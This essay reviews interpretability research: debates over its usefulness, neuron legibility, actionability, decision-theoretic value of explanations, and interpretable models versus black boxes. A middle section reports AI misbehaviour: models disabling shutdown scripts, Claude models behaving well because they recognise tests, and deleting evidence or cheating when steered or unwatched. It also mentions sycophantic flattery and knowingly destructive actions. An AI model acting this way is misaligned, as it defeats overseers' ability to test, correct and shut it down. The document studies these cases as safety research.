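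These findings suggest that the usual charge is too broad. Some people do use explanations, but they are mostly insiders who have other ways to investigate a model, and they often can't tell whether an explanation is correct.

### The case for research without an immediate use

Potts wrote a reply to the sceptics in August 2025, for a meeting of academic and industry researchers. Potts responds to the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand by arguing that people designed and built them and can inspect every step of their calculation. Biologists are not discouraged from studying systems that offer neither advantage.

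Other sceptics say the field has not led to better AI. Potts considers this unfair and lists counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat its rivals on ImageNet, the leading test at the time. Researchers later discovered "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect when a sequence has occurred before and predict that it will continue in the same way. This discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the Transformer. Studies of how Transformers track word order helped developers build models that can process much longer texts.

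These are real benefits, but Potts defines interpretability research broadly enough to include informal analysis guided by intuition, as long as it examines how networks learn and behave. Hardly anyone improves a model without doing some of that. The field is plainly useful under this definition, but that is little evidence that LIME, saliency maps or sparse autoencoders are useful.

Marius Mosbach and colleagues tested the field's influence more systematically in 2024. They mapped citations among more than 185,000 papers connected with two large language-processing conferences and surveyed 138 researchers. Work on interpretability and analysis was well cited outside its own area, and many researchers said they relied on it. However, the most influential papers from other areas tended to mention its findings without being driven by them.

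Another defence is that understanding is valuable even if nobody yet knows a use for it. David Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has argued for research driven by curiosity. Potts observes that people once dismissed number theory, information theory and neural networks as irrelevant. Modern encryption depends on number theory, which mathematicians began studying before they could name a practical use for it.

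An obvious weakness of the historical argument is that it lists only successes. Many obscure subjects have stayed obscure, and a reader in 1950 could not have predicted which ones would. The argument supports spending something on basic research, but it doesn't show how much to spend or which methods to fund.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly exempt research aimed mainly at scientific understanding, and criticize only methods that claim to help somebody. The dispute is about whether those methods deserve patience too. Their defenders can point out that deep learning itself advanced by trial and error before anyone had a theory of why it worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning always had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see whether a new network made fewer mistakes on a test. Interpretability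 has no equivalent measure, so a researcher can spend years inventing methods without finding out that they don't work.

This reply is strong when the methods are meant to help people make decisions. It is weaker for mechanistic interpretability, where a researcher who thinks that part of a network recognises dogs can remove that part and see whether the network stops recognising them. This tests whether the explanation is true, but not whether it is useful.

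Many people support interpretability research because they hope it will reveal dangerous tendencies in AI systems, but Potts concedes that he could not name a case where it had. Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in 2025 became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. The problem showed up in the model's behaviour, and the developers traced its causes with ordinary analysis. They fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions given to the model. As far as the public knows, nobody found or explained the problem by examining the model's activations. Potts writes that anyone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely for now on extensive attempts to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

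### Whether neural networks are more legible than researchers thought

The most optimistic recent argument came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who helped develop techniques for studying single neurons while at OpenAI. Researchers usually explained neurons that respond to several things at once by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If so, they have to untangle the network, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the evidence.

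The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. Other neurons seem to detect unrelated things only because their original function expanded step by step. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination of "iy" and "do it yourself" was arbitrary.

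In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of neurons) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and some from the definition of "one job". Cammarata says the percentages depend on where one draws the line, particularly for weak activations, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

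*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises further evidence from a later Goodfire technical post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The model therefore seems to need only a small minority of its neurons to predict any given piece of text almost as well. But testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this holds for those companies' models, because the designs are secret.

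Other researchers were more cautious. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and worried that the public would get an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not greatly change the overall picture. These objections are compatible with Cammarata's main observation. A person might describe each neuron and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer, and Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is an open question.

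Even if Cammarata is right, that doesn't show that interpretability research is useful. Legible neurons would make explanations easier to produce, but researchers would still have to show that the explanations help with a task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) have begun to do this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used individual neurons in open-weight language models, with no extra training, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

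Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. A developer relying on unlearning to make a model safe to publish would have good reason to reconsider. This connects a finding about neurons to a decision somebody has to make, though it is still some distance from an actual change of plan.

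### How much of the charge the defence answers

The defence refutes the broadest version of the charge, that interpretability research has no influence on anything. AI researchers use its findings and have improved some of their models as a result. But this does little for people subject to a model's decisions, such as Eric Loomis and the Houston teachers, whom a better image classifier would not have helped.

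The defence of curiosity-driven research also answers the complaint about vague goals, if the researchers say their goal is understanding. Many papers claim more. If a method's inventors promise that it will help doctors, they have to say which doctors and what it will help them do, and they can't avoid this by citing the history of number theory.

The complaint about toy settings is weaker than it was. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, so mechanistic interpretability has moved beyond clock arithmetic. But research on large models can still be far from real tasks, because a researcher can study one of the most capable models in the world using sentences made up for the experiment.

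It is harder to say whether researchers compare their methods with the right alternatives, because the literature counts did not measure this. About 74% of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey included comparisons with existing interpretability methods, but the survey question did not cover comparisons with a simpler technique from outside the field or with no explanation at all. Shone and Dunlap's use of keyword search shows that such a comparison need not be difficult.

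The defence is weakest on the absence of users. Potts's examples are all about improving models, and Mosbach and colleagues measured influence on other researchers. Even by the more generous counts, about four in five conference papers include no test with people. Their methods might help a doctor or a loan officer, but without such tests neither the researchers nor their readers know whether they would.

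A study that claims practical value therefore needs good answers to seven questions:

1. Which decision should the explanation change, and who makes that decision?
2. Could an interpretable model do the job, so that nobody needs a separate explanation?
3. Does the explanation match what the model really computes?
4. Does the method still work on real data, under the conditions in which people would use it?
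5. Does it do better than simpler methods, or no explanation, by enough to justify its running cost?
6. Do the people who are supposed to use the explanations make better decisions with them?
7. Can the people affected by a decision use the explanation to check it, contest it or get a different result?

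## Naming the decision an explanation should change

The asthma rule in the pneumonia project led the researchers to leave the neural networks out of their planned clinical trial. Many interpretability papers do not name a decision that their explanations should change. A team that wants its explanations to be useful should first say who will act on them, what that person would do differently, and how to tell whether the change is an improvement.

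### What counts as an action

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call a study actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as accuracy or safety. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. This definition excludes a finding that only helps researchers build a better explanation method, and an explanation that a doctor reads before doing what she had already planned.

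Orgad and colleagues describe actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a study specifies the action. A remark that the results "could inform safety research" is at the low end, and exact instructions are at the high end. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action works. Some papers are concrete but have little validation because they propose a specific use and never try it.

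One of their examples scores high on both. Agia and colleagues estimated how much each human demonstration in a robot's training data helped or harmed its performance. They then discarded the harmful demonstrations, and the robot learned to perform as well as the best existing systems from 33% of the original data.

The right action depends on who receives the explanation. Orgad and colleagues list five audiences:

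| Audience | Example of an action | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Experts in another field | Check the model's reasoning; change how they work | Explanations in terms of their own field |
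| End users | Trust or override an output | A short reason in everyday language |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | A summary of the whole system |

The list has no separate entry for people like Eric Loomis, who neither built nor used the tool that scored him. Earlier researchers used "actionable" mainly for explanations meant for such people, which tell a refused applicant what to change.

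### One vague aim, rewritten three times

A research team cannot test an aim such as "make chest X-ray models more transparent so that people can trust them", because it does not specify who should trust the model or what they should trust it with.

For a developer, the decision could be which images to crop or discard before retraining a faulty classifier. A team could give two groups of developers the same classifier and one day to repair it, with saliency maps for only one group. The maps helped if that group's classifiers are more accurate than the other group's on X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training images.

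A radiologist can't retrain the model and has to decide whether to accept its reading of one patient's X-ray. The goal could be for radiologists who see the explanation to overrule more of the model's wrong readings than those who see only its score, without overruling more of the correct ones. The correct readings have to be counted too, because an explanation that simply made radiologists suspicious of the model would also lead them to overrule more of the wrong ones.

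An auditor decides whether hospitals may use the model at all, and a saliency map of one patient's lungs gives little evidence for that decision. The team could train ten classifiers, secretly make five of them depend on the lettering at the edge of the image, and ask auditors which ones they would approve, with and without the maps. It would then compare how many faulty classifiers the auditors approved and how many sound ones they rejected in each condition.

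The same maps could pass the developer's test but fail the radiologist's, because a developer can look through hundreds of them and notice that they repeatedly highlight the lettering, while a radiologist has only a single patient's map.

### How much an explanation could help at best

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that explanations are a means to an end, and that researchers should describe that end as a decision problem. They would need to specify the possible actions, an uncertain fact that determines which action is best, the information available to the person deciding, and a rule for scoring the result. Her paper with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, which the post discusses, uses this framework to calculate, before anyone runs an experiment, how much an explanation could help.

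In a hypothetical hospital, 10% of pneumonia patients will deteriorate. Admitting a patient counts as a loss of 1, and sending home a patient who then deteriorates counts as a loss of 20. Without information about individual patients, the best policy is to admit everyone, for an average loss of 1, because sending everyone home would give an average loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the records divide patients into two equal groups, with risks of 2% and 18%, the hospital can send the low-risk group home at an average loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 within that group, which lowers the overall average to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. No explanation of these records can reduce the average loss by more than 0.3. If the two risks were 8% and 12%, the best policy would still be to admit everyone, and even a perfect explanation would not reduce the loss.

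Hullman calls this ceiling the theoretic value of explanation. A second check accounts for what doctors already know. If ideal use of the doctors' own predictions would bring the cost down to 0.72, the records can lower it by only another 0.02. Researchers should run an experiment with users only if both figures are large enough, and then compare the observed benefit with the ceiling. Otherwise, when an explanation makes no difference, they can't tell whether the explanation was bad or the task left no room for improvement.

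Under this framework, a perfectly rational doctor who had the patient's record and the model's output, and knew how they related to the outcome, would learn nothing from a feature attribution, because it is calculated from those two things. An attribution can help only because real people don't extract everything from the information in front of them. Hullman thinks it odd that many researchers don't count a statement of the model's uncertainty as an explanation, since it informs the decision directly.

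These calculations are reliable only if the data and the scoring rule are sound. The asthma rule was valuable because it revealed that the pneumonia records were misleading, which a ceiling calculated from the same records would not have shown. Readers of Hullman's post raised a related objection, that a scoring rule may leave out some of a person's values. One imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure, and who therefore approves the loan. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem itself is wrong, but thought most vague papers were vague for less interesting reasons.

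### Goals, proxy tasks and simple methods

Some goals can't be tested yet because they concern AI systems that don't exist. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team proposed a way to work toward such goals in December 2025, when it announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers first choose a "North Star", a long-term goal that would help make very capable AI safe. They then find a proxy task that stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models. They try the simplest methods first and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

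The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. By that standard, the team regretted much of its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, in which it had improved technical scores without learning what the method was good for.

An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how simple a method can be. While solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer, the model was told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers wanted, in the long term, to be able to tell whether apparent misbehaviour has an innocent explanation. They did not need to examine the model's activations, because its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown.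 When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The explanation may not apply to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example comes from the AI company Anthropic, which tests whether a model is misaligned before releasing it, meaning it acts against the intentions of its developers or users, and publishes the results in a report called a system card. Some of the tests are honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company and has been leaking its techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the model can delete the evidence without leaving a record.

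Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model did nothing misaligned in any of 100 honeypots, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But the new model remarked in more than 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

To investigate, Anthropic's researchers used steering vectors. They made four of them from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, they recorded the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model worked through the honeypots:

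new activations = old activations − c × (activations for "fictional" − activations for "real")

The constant c sets the steering strength. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense, so the researchers adjusted it by trial and error. They also tried ten directions from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. With some of them it also began to misbehave, in 8–9% of the honeypots at most, though most vectors gave between 1% and 5% or none at all. In the example above, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of tests:

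| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned without steering | Misaligned with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The best evidence that awareness of being tested mattered comes from a control experiment. Steering with ten random directions from the same sparse autoencoder, at the same strength, reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not simply the result of disturbing the model. The unsteered model had not mentioned a test in the deleted-files case, which suggests that it can be influenced by a suspicion it does not write down.

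The size of the effect is much less certain. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate the effect. Even if it were the only result, 8 cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors also contained something related to ethics, in which case subtracting them would have made the model less ethical as well as less suspicious. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for Claude models that misbehave without steering.

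The system card supports the conclusion that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. This is weaker than Google DeepMind's summary, which was that the tests had measured awareness of evaluation and not alignment. In the financial-crimes test, the model rarely mentioned being tested, and it behaved well with or without steering. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40% of the time, far more than the new model did even when steered. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also points out that the results do not show that the model is secretly misaligned. The 8% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, where people rarely set up such temptations.

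Still, this is close to the kind of case that Potts could not name in August 2025. The users were Anthropic's own auditors, who now had a reason to trust a score of zero less. Orgad and colleagues cite the audit as an example of high concreteness and high validation. By their own definition, though, somebody must have made a decision that they would not otherwise have made. Anthropic released the model, and only its confidence in the tests changed.

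### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic continued to use the method. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing awareness of evaluation, with additional tests of deception, flattery and knowledge of biology. According to a passage quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms" of misaligned behaviour. The results for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, were similar. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card, reports that the steered model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than two older models did without steering.

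The June card for Claude Mythos 5 describes another use. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. This finding affects the choice of remedy, because clearer rules might help a model that doesn't recognise a boundary but would probably do less for one that does. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the analysis of internals in its section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

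Critics have questioned how much the newer cards reveal. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that the models used as evaluators come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card includes almost no information on whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 2025 experiment was designed to measure that effect, and readers deciding how far to trust the tests need this information more than the 43% figure.

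Changing the prompt is simpler than steering and can supply some of the same evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers a single environment. It also measures only the effect of telling a model that it is being tested. Suspicions the model forms by itself may have a different effect, and steering is useful for studying those.

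All these cards come from Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results, including those for its own model o3. Google DeepMind found some of this awareness in Gemini 3 Pro by reading its training transcripts.

### Proxies that drift and users who never see the explanation

A proxy task can stop measuring progress towards the goal once researchers start optimising for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss every lie told by a model that doesn't state its intention.

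The Sonnet 4.5 experiment could easily have gone wrong in this way. Every vector made the model mention tests less often, including those that left its behaviour unchanged, so the obvious proxy of counting those mentions would have been a poor one. Choosing the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would have been worse, because it would have favoured a vector that simply made the model less ethical. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, told Google DeepMind that researchers should optimise for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested and not for the rate of misalignment, so that the rate remains a valid result.

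Even a proxy designed to test understanding of a model can sometimes be passed without it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to discover it. The teams had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful approaches were essentially sophisticated text searches. Investigators could not count on finding such documents if a model had acquired its goal naturally.

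The other common failure is that the explanation never reaches the person it was meant for. Bhatt's interviews showed that explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the model. Orgad and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the methods, which require specialist software and detailed knowledge of how networks work. Even a developer could not work out what to fix from a typical mechanistic interpretability finding, such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Secrecy is another obstacle, since an outside auditor without access to the model's weights could not have repeated Anthropic's steering experiment.

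Naming a user in a paper's introduction does not solve this. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. They advise researchers to give the intended user code or explicit instructions, and to carry out the proposed action themselves where they can.

### Discoveries nobody planned

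Some researchers object that fixed targets would exclude the most important discoveries. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement argued that nobody can predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans likely to bring results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, practical steps.

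Google DeepMind accepts that the objection might be right and thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, as Bau recommends, but it believes too many already do. As a compromise, it suggests that researchers explore freely for a limited period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that tests whether their insight is real. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents this as a way to fail quickly, since most ideas lead nowhere.

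The Sonnet 4.5 experiment's origin partly supports the objectors. According to Lindsey, it began without a proxy task, when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Researchers on another project that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations associated with a chatbot's usual persona. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not much help in finding one. A two-week limit might have stopped the persona project too early.

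Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and is among the first to study each new Claude model, when there is still a lot to find. Researchers without those advantages are more likely to spend months on work that yields nothing useful. The two groups disagree only about when to choose a target, and both expect researchers to test an insight on a concrete task before presenting it as useful.

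## Deciding whether a black box is needed at all

If a team chooses a model that people can read, it does not need a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who has worked on predictions in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a black box.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

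*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) treats a post hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that cannot replace the black box must therefore differ from it in some cases.

People who rely on an explanation of a black-box model often can't tell in which cases it is wrong. If an explanation agrees with a lender's network on 90% of applicants, the lender can find the other 10% by comparing the two outputs, but the reasons may differ even where the outputs match. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never uses race. A defendant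 who read that explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had used race.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate for tabular data, in which each column is a meaningful feature such as age or income. People accept explanations that might be wrong because they assume black boxes predict better, but they have no reason to if an interpretable model predicts equally well.

The logical point is weaker than it looks, because an explanation doesn't have to imitate the whole model. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" can be exactly true of a black box, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin replies that such statements don't help people combine a prediction with facts outside the data. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not realise this. Her reply is fair for judges,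 but less so for an applicant who only wants to know what to change. Much therefore depends on whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes.

### Three kinds of model that people can follow

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

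| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| At least five prior arrests | +1 more |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

In an invented example, a man is released at 22 with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance. He gets one point for having at least two arrests, one for the ordinance arrest and one for his age, for a total of 3 and an estimated risk of 88.1%. If he had been released at 30, he would have had 2 points and an estimated risk of 73.1%. The risks in the table come from the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − total)), but people can use the table without it.

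RiskSLIM, a machine-learning algorithm, chose these points. It looks for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimize the sum of the prediction error and a fixed penalty for each feature used. With ten candidate features there are 21^10 combinations, about 17 trillion, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without testing each one. Doctors have written hundreds of similar scores by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding terms before turning to RiskSLIM.

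A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from Florida data:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
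4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

If the 22-year-old's three arrests count as offences, the list predicts that he will be arrested again. It also predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and anyone can see that and object to it. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, it keeps a rule only if the rule corrects at least one case in 200.

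A generalised additive model, like the later one for pneumonia, has curves in place of fixed weights. For the lender it would be:

score = constant + f₁(years in job) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(debt as a share of income)

An additive model gives each feature its own curve. In a lending model, the curve for years in the job might rise steeply for two years and then level off, which a single weight cannot express. A loan officer reads one value from each chart and adds them up. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which a person can read from a coloured grid. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Additive models have trouble when a risk depends on many features at once. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for elderly patients with kidney disease who also take a second drug. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*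 (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on datasets where such combinations dominate.

### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, disagreed with Rudin about how often interpretable models are as accurate as others. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), they accepted that this is true in some applications, but called restricting machine learning to interpretable models "often a severe limitation".

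COMPAS is Rudin's favourite example. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared it with rule lists made by CORELS, using ProPublica's Florida data. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested rule lists on each part after training them on the other nine. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. On average, the rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. The difference is negligible because each figure varied by nearly two percentage points between parts.

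COMPAS's long questionnaire therefore gave it no measurable advantage. But COMPAS is secret rather than complex, so this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. The readable rules also didn't remove the racial disparity, as both methods wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones.

For several years, comparisons with complex models also supported Rudin's view. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models were as accurate as black boxes on the contest data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared additive models with two complex methods on ten datasets from areas such as healthcare and finance. EBMs were among the three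 most accurate methods, along with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

More recent studies reached similar conclusions. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), their study compared seven additive models with two classical interpretable models and five black boxes on 20 datasets. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, although their advantage had narrowed over time.

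The newest results are much less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They rate methods by Elo, a system borrowed from chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) gives a leaderboard from November 2026, from which these five entries come:

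| Method | Kind of model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive model | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | Many averaged trees | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 949 | 35% |

Tabular foundation models such as Kumo-Tabular are neural networks that learn from many tables and can then make predictions for a new one. By these ratings, an EBM should lose to XGBoost on about two datasets in three and to Kumo-Tabular on nearly all datasets. The EBM still does better than the random forest, which few people can interpret.

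Elo counts wins regardless of their size. The last column of the table shows the size of the gaps by comparing each method's error with that of the best method on the same dataset. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.85, which is 0.15 short of perfect. Reducing this shortfall by 21% would raise the AUC to about 0.88. That difference might matter to a hospital but not to a marketing department. The EBM's performance was closer to XGBoost's in classifying cases, as in bail and loan decisions, than in predicting quantities such as prices.

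Averages hide how widely the performance gap between black-box and interpretable models varies across datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. On another, XGBoost scored 0.942, a decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression only 0.476. A team that tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would have greatly overestimated how much performance they would lose by using an interpretable model.

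### Whether fixed datasets are a fair test

Rudin's main reply is that benchmarks leave out most of the work in a real project, where people read the model, notice something odd, correct the data and train again. Rudin helped Con Edison predict failures in New York's power grid from messy records dating back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin recalls that a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When the team switched to simple models, Con Edison's engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data. After the corrections, the simple models were more accurate than the black boxes had been.

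This mechanism is plausible, and the pneumonia team found its asthma problem similarly. But Rudin gives no figures for the improvement, and a single project has no control group. A team with a black box can also clean its data, though with less guidance about where to look. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not create new features from the data and that doing so could change their rankings.

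Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended Rudin's claim beyond whole projects, writing in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy even on fixed datasets. The 2026 leaderboard contradicts this, at least for additive and linear models compared with the best foundation models. The defensible claim is that the loss is often small and sometimes zero, and that a team can find out only by measuring it.

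### Why a good simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many very different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model, within some chosen family, whose error is at most a small amount ε above the lowest achievable:

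error of the model ≤ lowest error + ε

If ε is one percentage point and the best model is wrong 33% of the time, every model that is wrong at most 34% of the time belongs to the set.

Rudin argues that a large set of varied models probably includes some simple ones. Noise tends to make the set large. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things missing from the data, so even the best model makes many mistakes and a wide range of others are nearly as accurate. There may also be too little data to tell the models apart. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a test would often fail to distinguish a model with 65% accuracy from one with 67%. In the 2026 interview, Rudin says that she and her collaborators have proved that simple models match complex ones under very general conditions when the data are noisy.

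By this argument, a good simple model is likely but not guaranteed for a particular dataset. Arrests, loan defaults and many medical outcomes are hard to predict, so a simple model has a good chance of performing nearly as well as the best one. When a task has little noise and the answer depends on complicated combinations of features, fewer models will come close to the best one, and all of them may be complex.

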